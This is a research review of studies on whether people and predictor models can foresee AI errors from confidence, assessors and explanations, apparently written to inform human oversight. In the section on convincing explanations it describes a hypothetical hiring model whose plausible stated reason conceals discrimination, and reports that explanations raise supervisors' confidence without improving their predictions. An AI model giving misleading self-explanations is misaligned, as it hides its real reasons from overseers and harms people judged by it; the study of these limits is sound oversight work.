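Before a language model answers, a user can judge whether it will go wrong only from the question and past experience. Afterwards, the user can also look for signs of doubt in the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people use those signs. It compared people's confidence in an answer with the model's confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to the answer internally, which users normally don't see.

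In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2022 to 2024. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%:

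| Model | Model's internal confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had information about their likely errors that their explanations left out. Users were also generally overconfident. For GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the actual share of correct answers by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

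Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly. People who expected the accuracy they saw in everyday use might have been overconfident for that reason alone. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

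In a second experiment, 179 other people saw GPT-3.5 explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version stated only how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when told only how sure the model was. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people took length as a sign of quality.

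The researchers also varied whether the explanation said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. In the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Developers could therefore help users by having models express doubt when their internal confidence is low. But *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models such as GPT-4o, though better than smaller ones at estimating their own accuracy, were still overconfident on open-ended questions.

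Knowing which answers to doubt did not help people find the right ones. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and these answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants didn't know the subject. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An overseer in this position could still help by passing doubtful answers to an expert.

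### Forecasting errors with another program

A program might do better than people at predicting which questions a model will get wrong, because it can learn from thousands of past answers. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested this with programs called assessors. An assessor learns from a model's record on past questions, then estimates the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly. The estimate is based only on the question, so a user could reject the question or send it to a person before the model answers.

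The researchers paired 41 models, including 2024 versions of GPT-4o, with 12 assessors each. Most assessors were little better or worse than guessing. Given one question that the model would answer correctly and one that it would fail, the best assessors rated the first higher about 70% of the time. That is higher than the roughly 60% for users in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures come from different questions and models, and those users had also read the answer.

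Oversight depends more on how many questions a user can safely leave to the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues set a tolerable error rate and measured the share of questions that an assessor could accept while keeping the model's error rate below that limit. This share, which they call the predictably valid region, was fairly large at a tolerance of 20%, far smaller at 10%, and close to zero below 5%.

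Low error rates are hard to reach even with the best model in the test, which was right 75% of the time. Out of 100 questions, it would get 25 wrong. Suppose an assessor accepts all 75 questions that the model will answer correctly. To keep errors below 20% of the accepted questions, the assessor has to reject 7 of the 25 that the model will get wrong. To keep them below 5%, it has to reject 22. An assessor that can't separate the two groups this well must also reject many questions that the model would have answered correctly.

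The assessors did worse on a second set of questions, which they had not been trained on. This is a serious limitation, since people often bring new kinds of questions to a language model. But the assessors used simple, standard statistical methods on the text of the question, and the researchers did not try assessors that look at the model's internal activity. Better methods might find patterns that these missed.

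Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the mistakes of one assessor, a program trained on GPT-4o's record to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. A person might have made the same mistakes. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong, the five that the assessor was most confident it would get right were short, and many seemed straightforward. Of the questions GPT-4o got right, the five that the assessor was least confident about were very long, and many were about law or engineering. Ten questions are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that GPT-4o's errors weren't always on questions that looked difficult, even to a program trained on its record.

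### Whether this still holds for newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2024, so their error rates are out of date. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the measurements of Vafa, Zhou or Steyvers and their colleagues with human participants and newer models. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes plausible citations and confidently wrong answers that users still miss, but it is a news report, not a comparable experiment.

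More accurate models could make people's predictions better or worse. If developers have eliminated most errors on easy questions, as GPT-4's results in science suggest is possible, then someone who sees a model solve a hard problem can now safely trust it with an easier one. If the remaining errors are rare but still scattered across easy and hard questions, the same reasoning will still sometimes mislead the user. Testing current models on Zhou and colleagues' easiest questions would help show which has happened.

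## Testing whether explanations help people predict a classifier

People who know a system only from its past answers often misjudge where it will fail next. The second link in the argument for oversight is that explanations should help them. Researchers tested this on classifiers well before chatbots became common. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe their experiments as the first to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions.

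They trained small neural networks for two tasks. In the text task, the network classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the tabular task, the network classified records of facts about people by whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks correctly classified about 81% of the sentences and 83% of the records.

### What participants saw

One of the sentences was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The classifier labeled it positive. A program then swapped some words for related ones, producing "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Participants had to predict how the classifier would label the second sentence, using an explanation of its output for the first.

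Some participants saw an explanation made with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for each word. The explanation showed five words with their weights, plus the baseline to which the formula adds them. For the bittersweet film, the baseline was 0.91 and every weight was smaller than 0.04. Removing all three words that changed would still have left the total above 0.8, so the explanation, which contained nothing about the new words, suggested another positive output.

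Anchor, a second method, looks for a rule under which the classifier almost always returns the same output. Here the rule was that the sentence contains "bittersweet". The new sentence didn't contain that word, so the rule didn't apply and participants learned little.

A decision boundary explanation shows how to change an input, step by step, until the output flips. Participants saw that the classifier would call "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" negative. They then had to work out whether the teary film resembled the sappy one in the ways that affect the classifier's output.

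The prototype method uses its own classifier, which compares each new sentence with 40 stored examples per category and assigns it the category of the closest one. Participants saw the closest example and the words that mattered most to the match. For the bittersweet film, the example was a line praising a first-time director for working around the sappier parts of his screenplay, and no word mattered enough to be listed. Finally, a composite explanation combined all four methods.

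The classifier labeled the teary film negative. After participants saw explanations, only 7 of their 13 responses were correct, and no explanation method improved on their earlier guesses. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would need to distinguish what was sufficient for an output from what was necessary.

Explanations worked better for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the classifier also labeled positive. The program had replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME listed as the important positive words. With LIME or prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, compared with 3 of 6 before the explanations.

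### Predicting before and after

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second test with a different method and task. After excluding three tests, Hase and Bansal had 39, each covering one method and one task. The forward simulation part went as follows:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the correct categories and the classifier's outputs, but without explanations.
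2. They predicted the classifier's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants never saw an explanation of an output they had to predict, because the explanation could have revealed it. For one film review, LIME's baseline was 0.54 and its weights added up to −0.13. The total, 0.41, is below 0.5, so a participant could have worked out that the label was negative without understanding why the classifier assigned it. This problem is called label leakage, and several earlier studies had not prevented it.

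In the counterfactual part, participants saw an input, its correct category, the classifier's output and a changed version of the input. They predicted the output for the changed version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Here they could keep the explanation in front of them, because they already knew the original output.

Hase and Bansal also chose inputs that the classifier got right half the time, so always giving the correct category would have scored only 50%. In the counterfactual part, half of the changes flipped the output, so always answering "no change" would also have scored 50%. Participants had to answer every item. If they could have skipped some, a method whose rules cover very few inputs would have looked better than it was.

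The table shows how much accuracy changed after the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The text and tabular columns contain the same responses as the forward and counterfactual columns, sorted differently:

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
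| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. If no explanation had any effect, about one interval in 20 would still exclude zero by chance. But the intervals are so wide that most of these methods could have helped by 10 points without the study detecting it. The 2,166 responses came from few people, with an average of about four tests for each method and task. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously.

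They suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

The before-and-after design also has a weakness. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, and no group predicted twice without explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that practice could therefore have affected the second round. In the counterfactual test all five methods have positive estimates, as one would expect if participants improved with practice. Practice would make the two positive results less convincing, but it can't explain why the other gains were so small.

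### Explanations that people liked

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and composite explanations had the highest average ratings in both tasks, although composite explanations did not clearly improve people's predictions in either. Prototype explanations had the lowest average rating on tabular data, at 4.2.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether participants predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more useful, though a modest relationship remains possible. A developer who chooses explanations by user ratings could easily pick one that doesn't help users.

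### Predicting answers about pictures

Two years earlier, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested explanations for a system that answers questions about pictures. The system, which they called Vicki, chose from a list of 1,000 answers and had some quirks. For example, when asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it would name the picture's main colour.

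The researchers hired 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 pictures, some participants learned after each prediction how Vicki had done. The researchers then measured everyone's accuracy on the other 50, without feedback.

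| Share predicted correctly | Vicki's success or failure | Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The simple rule was to always predict success, or to predict Vicki's most common answer to that question. Feedback helped a lot, probably because Vicki's answers, like Marvin's errors, followed recurring patterns.

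Explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted Vicki, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without naming the answers) and two kinds of map showing which parts of the picture influenced it. One participant commented that Vicki could look at the right spot and still answer wrongly. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

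The confidence chart shown to participants may have left out most of the information useful for predicting Vicki's failures. A small neural network that used the chart's five numbers to predict those failures was right 61.4% of the time, barely better than always predicting success. A network that used Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time. The researchers included these networks only to put human performance in perspective.

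### Wolves, leaves and foxes

To avoid the practice effects in Hase and Bansal's design, Colin and colleagues showed each participant one kind of explanation or none. They tested six kinds of attribution maps, which are images that mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or 30 per condition.

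In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They saw maps only while studying, again to prevent label leakage, but could look back at the five examples while predicting. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, which the researchers computed without using the classifier. If those maps had helped, the benefit could have come from people paying closer attention.

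The first task used a classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The idea came from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. It described a classifier deliberately trained to label animals in snow as wolves, and reported that graduate students trusted the classifier much less after seeing explanations. Colin and colleagues instead asked people to predict what their classifier would do.

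In the second task, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard image classifier often confused. For the wolves and foxes, half of the images were ones that the classifier got wrong. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted this share of outputs correctly:

| What participants saw | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
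|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

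Colin and colleagues suspect that the best method depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. Grad-CAM marks broad regions, which suits a snowy background but is too coarse for the veins of a leaf. Saliency maps mark individual pixels, so they can show veins but turn a background into scattered specks. A user who does not yet know which features the classifier uses would have trouble choosing between them.

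For the foxes, Colin and colleagues argue that the problem is with attribution maps in general. A map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it marks the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their shape, their length or something else. They also measured how alike the marked regions of the two categories looked, and maps generally helped less when the regions were more alike. But similarity doesn't account for every result, since Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves even though the regions it marked were about as similar as those on any of the fox maps.

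More faithful maps would not necessarily have helped either. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the pixels that a map marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. But the methods also differed in how their maps looked, so it is hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness.

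Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating both the classifier and its explanations. They showed 200 people line charts with highlighted stretches that overlapped the part determining the classifier's output by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55% than at 100%, but the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. More faithful explanations can therefore help people predict a system, but many people will still not work out its rule.

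### Foreseeing errors and recognising them

The wolf task offers the best evidence here that explanations can help people foresee errors. Someone who knows that the classifier associates snow with wolves can expect it to misclassify a husky in the snow. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 82.5% of all outputs. About half of the outputs were wrong, so these participants must have predicted at least about 65% of the wrong ones. But they also had to recognise a husky to know that these outputs were wrong.

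The wolf classifier also had one large, visible flaw. The foxes are closer to an ordinary failure, and the maps did not help there. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) had already found that such maps could make people's predictions worse. They showed people photographs with the correct labels, told them that a classifier had mislabeled each one, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. In the more tightly controlled of their two experiments, people were right 73% of the time without maps and 63% with them. The drop was clearest when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or relied on the background. Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be unreliable when the classifier fails.

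*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reached a more favourable result than Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Explanations helped people predict when a system would answer questions about pictures incorrectly, and the explanations that people rated as more helpful did help them more. But an improvement measured only on wrong answers can also come from people predicting failure more often, which would cause more false alarms.

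All of these participants made their predictions before seeing the output, but an overseer often sees the output first and has to decide whether to believe it. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) tested how well people make that decision on questions that take two steps, such as finding out who founded a company and then who that person's mother is. Fifty people judged whether a language model's answers were correct, and half of the answers were. People were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5% when they also saw how the model answered each step separately. A mistake in a step was a warning sign, because the model got 85% of the steps right when its final answer was correct and 64% when it was wrong.

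Neither Hase and Bansal nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues report separately how well people predicted right and wrong outputs, so we can't tell from their averages how many errors an overseer would have foreseen. The participants also had nothing to approve, correct or stop. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left open whether people who predict a system better also work better with it, and later experiments suggest that predicting a system well may not lead to better decisions.

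In several of these studies, half of the outputs were wrong by design, so participants encountered errors far more often than users of a good classifier would. Hase and Bansal told participants about this even split and checked that they understood it. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation would make people look for rare errors.

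## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Most of the explanations in the classifier experiments came from separate methods such as LIME. A language model can instead explain its own answer in ordinary language, which is called a self-explanation. It either reasons step by step before it answers (chain of thought) or justifies the answer afterwards (post-hoc explanation). A self-explanation often contains a general claim that readers can apply to other questions. Chen and colleagues tested how often the model's answers to those questions agree with the claim.

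In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. It explained that bacon is pork, which people in Morocco do not commonly eat for religious reasons. Anyone who reads this will expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, yet it led readers to a wrong prediction.

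### Precision and generality

Let h(x′) be the answer that a reader of the explanation expects to a related question x′, and o(x′) the answer the model actually gives. Chen and colleagues drop the questions for which the reader expects no particular answer and call the remaining set C\*. Precision is the share of C\* on which the reader was right:

precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)].

The sum runs over the questions in C\*, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

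Generality measures how varied those questions are. If α(x′, x″) is the similarity of two questions, from 0 to 1, then

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C\*.

The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it lets the reader predict the model's answers about many more kinds of people and food.

Suppose a reader of the Casablanca explanation asks whether it is hard to find pork belly there, whether it is difficult to find a pepperoni pizza, and whether it is easy to find a café. The explanation suggests yes for the first two but doesn't imply an answer about the café, so C\* contains two questions. GPT-4 answered no about pork belly. If it answered yes about the pizza, precision would be 1/2. One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct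 words across the two, ignoring words like "is" and "to". The two questions in C\* share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.25 and the generality is 0.75.

Explanations could easily achieve high precision if they applied only to near-copies of the original question. In the experiments, though, precision was almost uncorrelated with how wide a range of questions an explanation applied to.

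### How well people predicted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Mechanical Turk workers who had gotten at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could fill gaps with common sense. For example, if the model had explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, they were to expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can.

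Three workers judged each question, and they agreed only moderately. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought it let them predict the model's answer about whether turtles outlive sharks, and others did not.

| Precision | Reasoning before the answer | Justification after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

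The average was about 80%. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more informative than a justification written after it, since the answer follows from the reasoning, but they found no clear difference.

The researchers also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect misleading explanations. When people explained their own answers and then answered related questions, precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples. Better explanations than GPT-4's are therefore possible on this task.

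The effect of the explanations is harder to judge, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard, someone who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading any explanation. The 80% also covers only the questions in C\*, which were about 59% of the total. Someone who was right on 80% of those and flipped a coin for the rest would have predicted about two thirds of all the answers.

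Some failed predictions may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that lacks the fact that pigs are omnivores could answer no to a question about pigs without contradicting its explanation. A supervisor who relied on the prediction would still be wrong about the model's answer.

### Convincing explanations that do not predict

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. The raters partly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.388. But when the researchers compared the four explanations of each question, two from each model, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012), so the more plausible explanations were no better for prediction.

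A modest relationship could still exist, because noise in the precision scores would weaken any observed correlation. With ten related questions per explanation and 59% of them usable, each score is based on about six answers, so a single answer can change it by 17 percentage points.

A hiring example on Chen and colleagues' conference poster shows why this matters for oversight. A model rejects a female software engineer and gives her limited proficiency in programming as the reason. A supervisor who accepts this explanation will expect the model to reject a man with the same skills. If the model would accept him, the explanation conceals discrimination. The supervisor could discover this by changing the applicant's sex and running the model again, but has little reason to try if the explanation is convincing.

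A convincing explanation can also misdirect a supervisor who has time to check only some outputs. The supervisor will tend to check the cases that the explanation leaves open and trust the ones it seems to settle. Precision measures failures in those seemingly settled cases, and GPT-4 departed from readers' expectations in nearly a fifth of them.

Developers often train language models on human ratings of their outputs. Chen and colleagues warn that this training rewards plausible explanations and may not make them more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

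### News summaries and medical suggestions

A yes/no answer either matches a prediction or it doesn't. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether explanations let readers foresee parts of its content. They used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise news articles and answer health questions from a Taiwanese website, with an explanation each time. The test then had four steps:

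1. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points, for example that a summary should include the key event and a quotation.
2. It wrote three new articles or health questions to which the explanation should apply, and produced an output for each.
3. Students checked whether every point applied to the new input. If not, the researchers left that input out.
4. For the remaining inputs, the students checked which points appeared in the new output. Precision is the share that did.

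If an explanation has four points and three of them appear in the new summary, precision is 0.75. In medical explanations, a symptom in the question leads to a different item in the answer, so the students looked for the patient's details in the new question and for the recommended actions in the new answer.

| Task and type of explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News, reasoning before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
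| News, justification after it | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical, reasoning before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical, justification after it | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The explanations thus matched the model's behaviour much better for news. They were more general partly because the instructions told the model to describe summaries in abstract terms, without mentioning the topic.

The medical scores are less certain than the news scores. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation gave it as a possible cause. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the necessary details, compared with 74 of the 76 news articles.

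Low precision may also be appropriate in medicine. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model advises someone who has chest pain during exercise to exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may advise them to stop taking it. A model that repeated its first advice would be more predictable but give worse advice.

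The study by Limpijankit and colleagues shows that the model described its summaries fairly accurately, but not that readers learned anything from the descriptions. The researchers conclude that explanations help users predict summaries, but their students only compared a list of points with a finished summary and never made a prediction. The researchers assumed that a reader would have expected every point. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation.

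### Predictions with and without the explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The researchers chose 50 StrategyQA questions and altered each in seven ways. Students saw an original question, GPT-4's answer to it and an altered version, then guessed whether GPT-4 would answer the altered version yes or no. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a short reason. The researchers told them to predict what "the robot" would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

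| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added an "if" meant to reverse the right answer | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
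| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, the explanations added one correct prediction in 50. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 (just above "moderately confident") to 4.38 (well above "confident"). Hong and Roth acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well, so the true gain in accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero. Practice could also account for some of either increase, as in Hase and Bansal's design.

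A supervisor whose confidence rises this much will probably check less. If the accuracy of their predictions has barely changed, they will then miss more of the model's unexpected answers.

Students did worse than chance on the questions with an added "if", even after reading the explanation. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no and explained that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight. The altered question added the condition that someone had modified the Oscars to meet the specifications for size, shape and weight. This removes the differences in shape and weight but leaves the difference in purpose, and readers can't tell from the explanation which reason was decisive.

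### The reasons people gave

Comments from some students suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a statement that applies directly to the altered question. One student used GPT-4's remark that a national programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students to predict an answer about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Hong and Roth report that the largest gains came in cases like this.

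When the altered question was almost the same as the original, students expected the same answer and were often right before they saw the explanation, so it could add little. Other explanations did not cover the condition that had changed. For example, GPT-4 had said that something was possible "if all conditions align", and one student could not tell whether it would still say a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 under the new conditions.

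Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student concluded from it that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The detail was plausible but did not determine GPT-4's answer.

Hong and Roth selected these comments to illustrate their results, so they don't show how common each pattern was. The instructions listed "same conditions, same answer" as a typical way to reason and encouraged students to quote the explanation, which may also have shaped the comments.

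### Expecting the model to repeat itself

Someone who expects the same answer every time is anchoring on the model's first answer. To measure this, Hong and Roth count how often a predictor's guess about the altered question equals the model's answer to the original one. If aᵢ is the model's first answer on item i, ŷᵢ the predictor's guess and N the number of items, anchoring is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = aᵢ].

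They calculate A, the share of cases in which the predictor expects a repeat, without and with explanations. They then do the same for only the items on which the first answer was wrong. If A falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the predictor expects a repeat in 10 fewer cases out of 100.

Wrong first answers matter most to a supervisor, who has to judge how far each mistake extends. If a model gives the wrong tax rate for one electronic book, it may do so for all of them, or only for that one.

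Hong and Roth report anchoring only for the language models that replaced the students. With GPT-4's explanations, their stronger predictor, GPT-4.1, predicted a repeat of the first answer less often for every kind of altered question, by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the first answer was wrong, the drop was 20 to 30 points on follow-ups written by language models and 1 to 15 points on the other questions. They take this as evidence that explanations help to correct wrong answers.

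But less anchoring is an improvement only when the model changes its answer. Across the full set of questions, the model's answer changed for 35 to 53% of the altered questions, depending on their type, so expecting a repeat was often right. A model with a misconception may well repeat its mistake, and a predictor who expects a correct answer would then be wrong. Anchoring should therefore be judged together with accuracy, which did rise for these predictors. The results also may not apply to people, since the predictors and the students made the same guess only about 60% of the time.

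In Hong and Roth's later comparison, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini, rather than people, predicted how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, and naming the sentence that most influenced the first answer increased it by 10 to 17. Justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points, and naming a single influential word made almost no difference.

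Much of the gain from a model's reasoning had little to do with that model. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama 3, and an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models. According to the prompts printed in the paper, GPT-5-mini saw the questions but not the passage, so reasoning that quoted the passage could help it find the right answer, which any of the models was likely to give. A supervisor who has the passage would probably gain less.

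### Older models and undetected errors

None of these studies tested a model that was current in October 2026. The students in Hong and Roth's 2026 study read explanations by GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The newest model in any of the studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, but Limpijankit and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo in place of students when they examined its explanations. Newer models may give better explanations. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA, but Chen and colleagues caution that the two models differ in many ways besides size.

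None of the studies measured error detection either. Chen and colleagues' second task shows that a model can be predictable even when it is often wrong. The models had to pick which of two replies people had preferred, and GPT-4 predicted their choices. Precision was 89%, higher than on StrategyQA, although the models chose the preferred reply only 67% of the time.

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues say there were uses they had not tested, including finding faults in a model. Hong and Roth could test whether people recognise wrong answers by adding one question to their experiment. After each prediction, students would say whether GPT-4's first answer was correct, once without the explanation and once with it. That would also show whether the extra confidence leads them to accept more wrong answers.

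## Replacing the human predictor with another model

Researchers need a new round of human predictions for every new model or type of explanation, and newer models have often replaced the tested model by the time the results appear. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to make the predictions. ALMANACS (2023) was an early benchmark that scored explanations of language models by simulatability.

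Using a model as the predictor saves a lot of human time. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models make about 406,000 pairs of predictions, one without an explanation and one with it. A person taking 30 seconds per prediction would have needed almost 6,800 hours. A model can also score explanations during training, when a developer needs thousands of judgements before the next round can start.

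### A test of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including the 2025 models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered two-choice questions and explained its choices. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

Mayne and colleagues paired each question with another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Only the moral dilemmas were generated by a program. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in total. Earlier studies had edited the original question automatically, which could produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

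As in Hong and Roth's experiment, each predictor guessed the model's answer to the changed question first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

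| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
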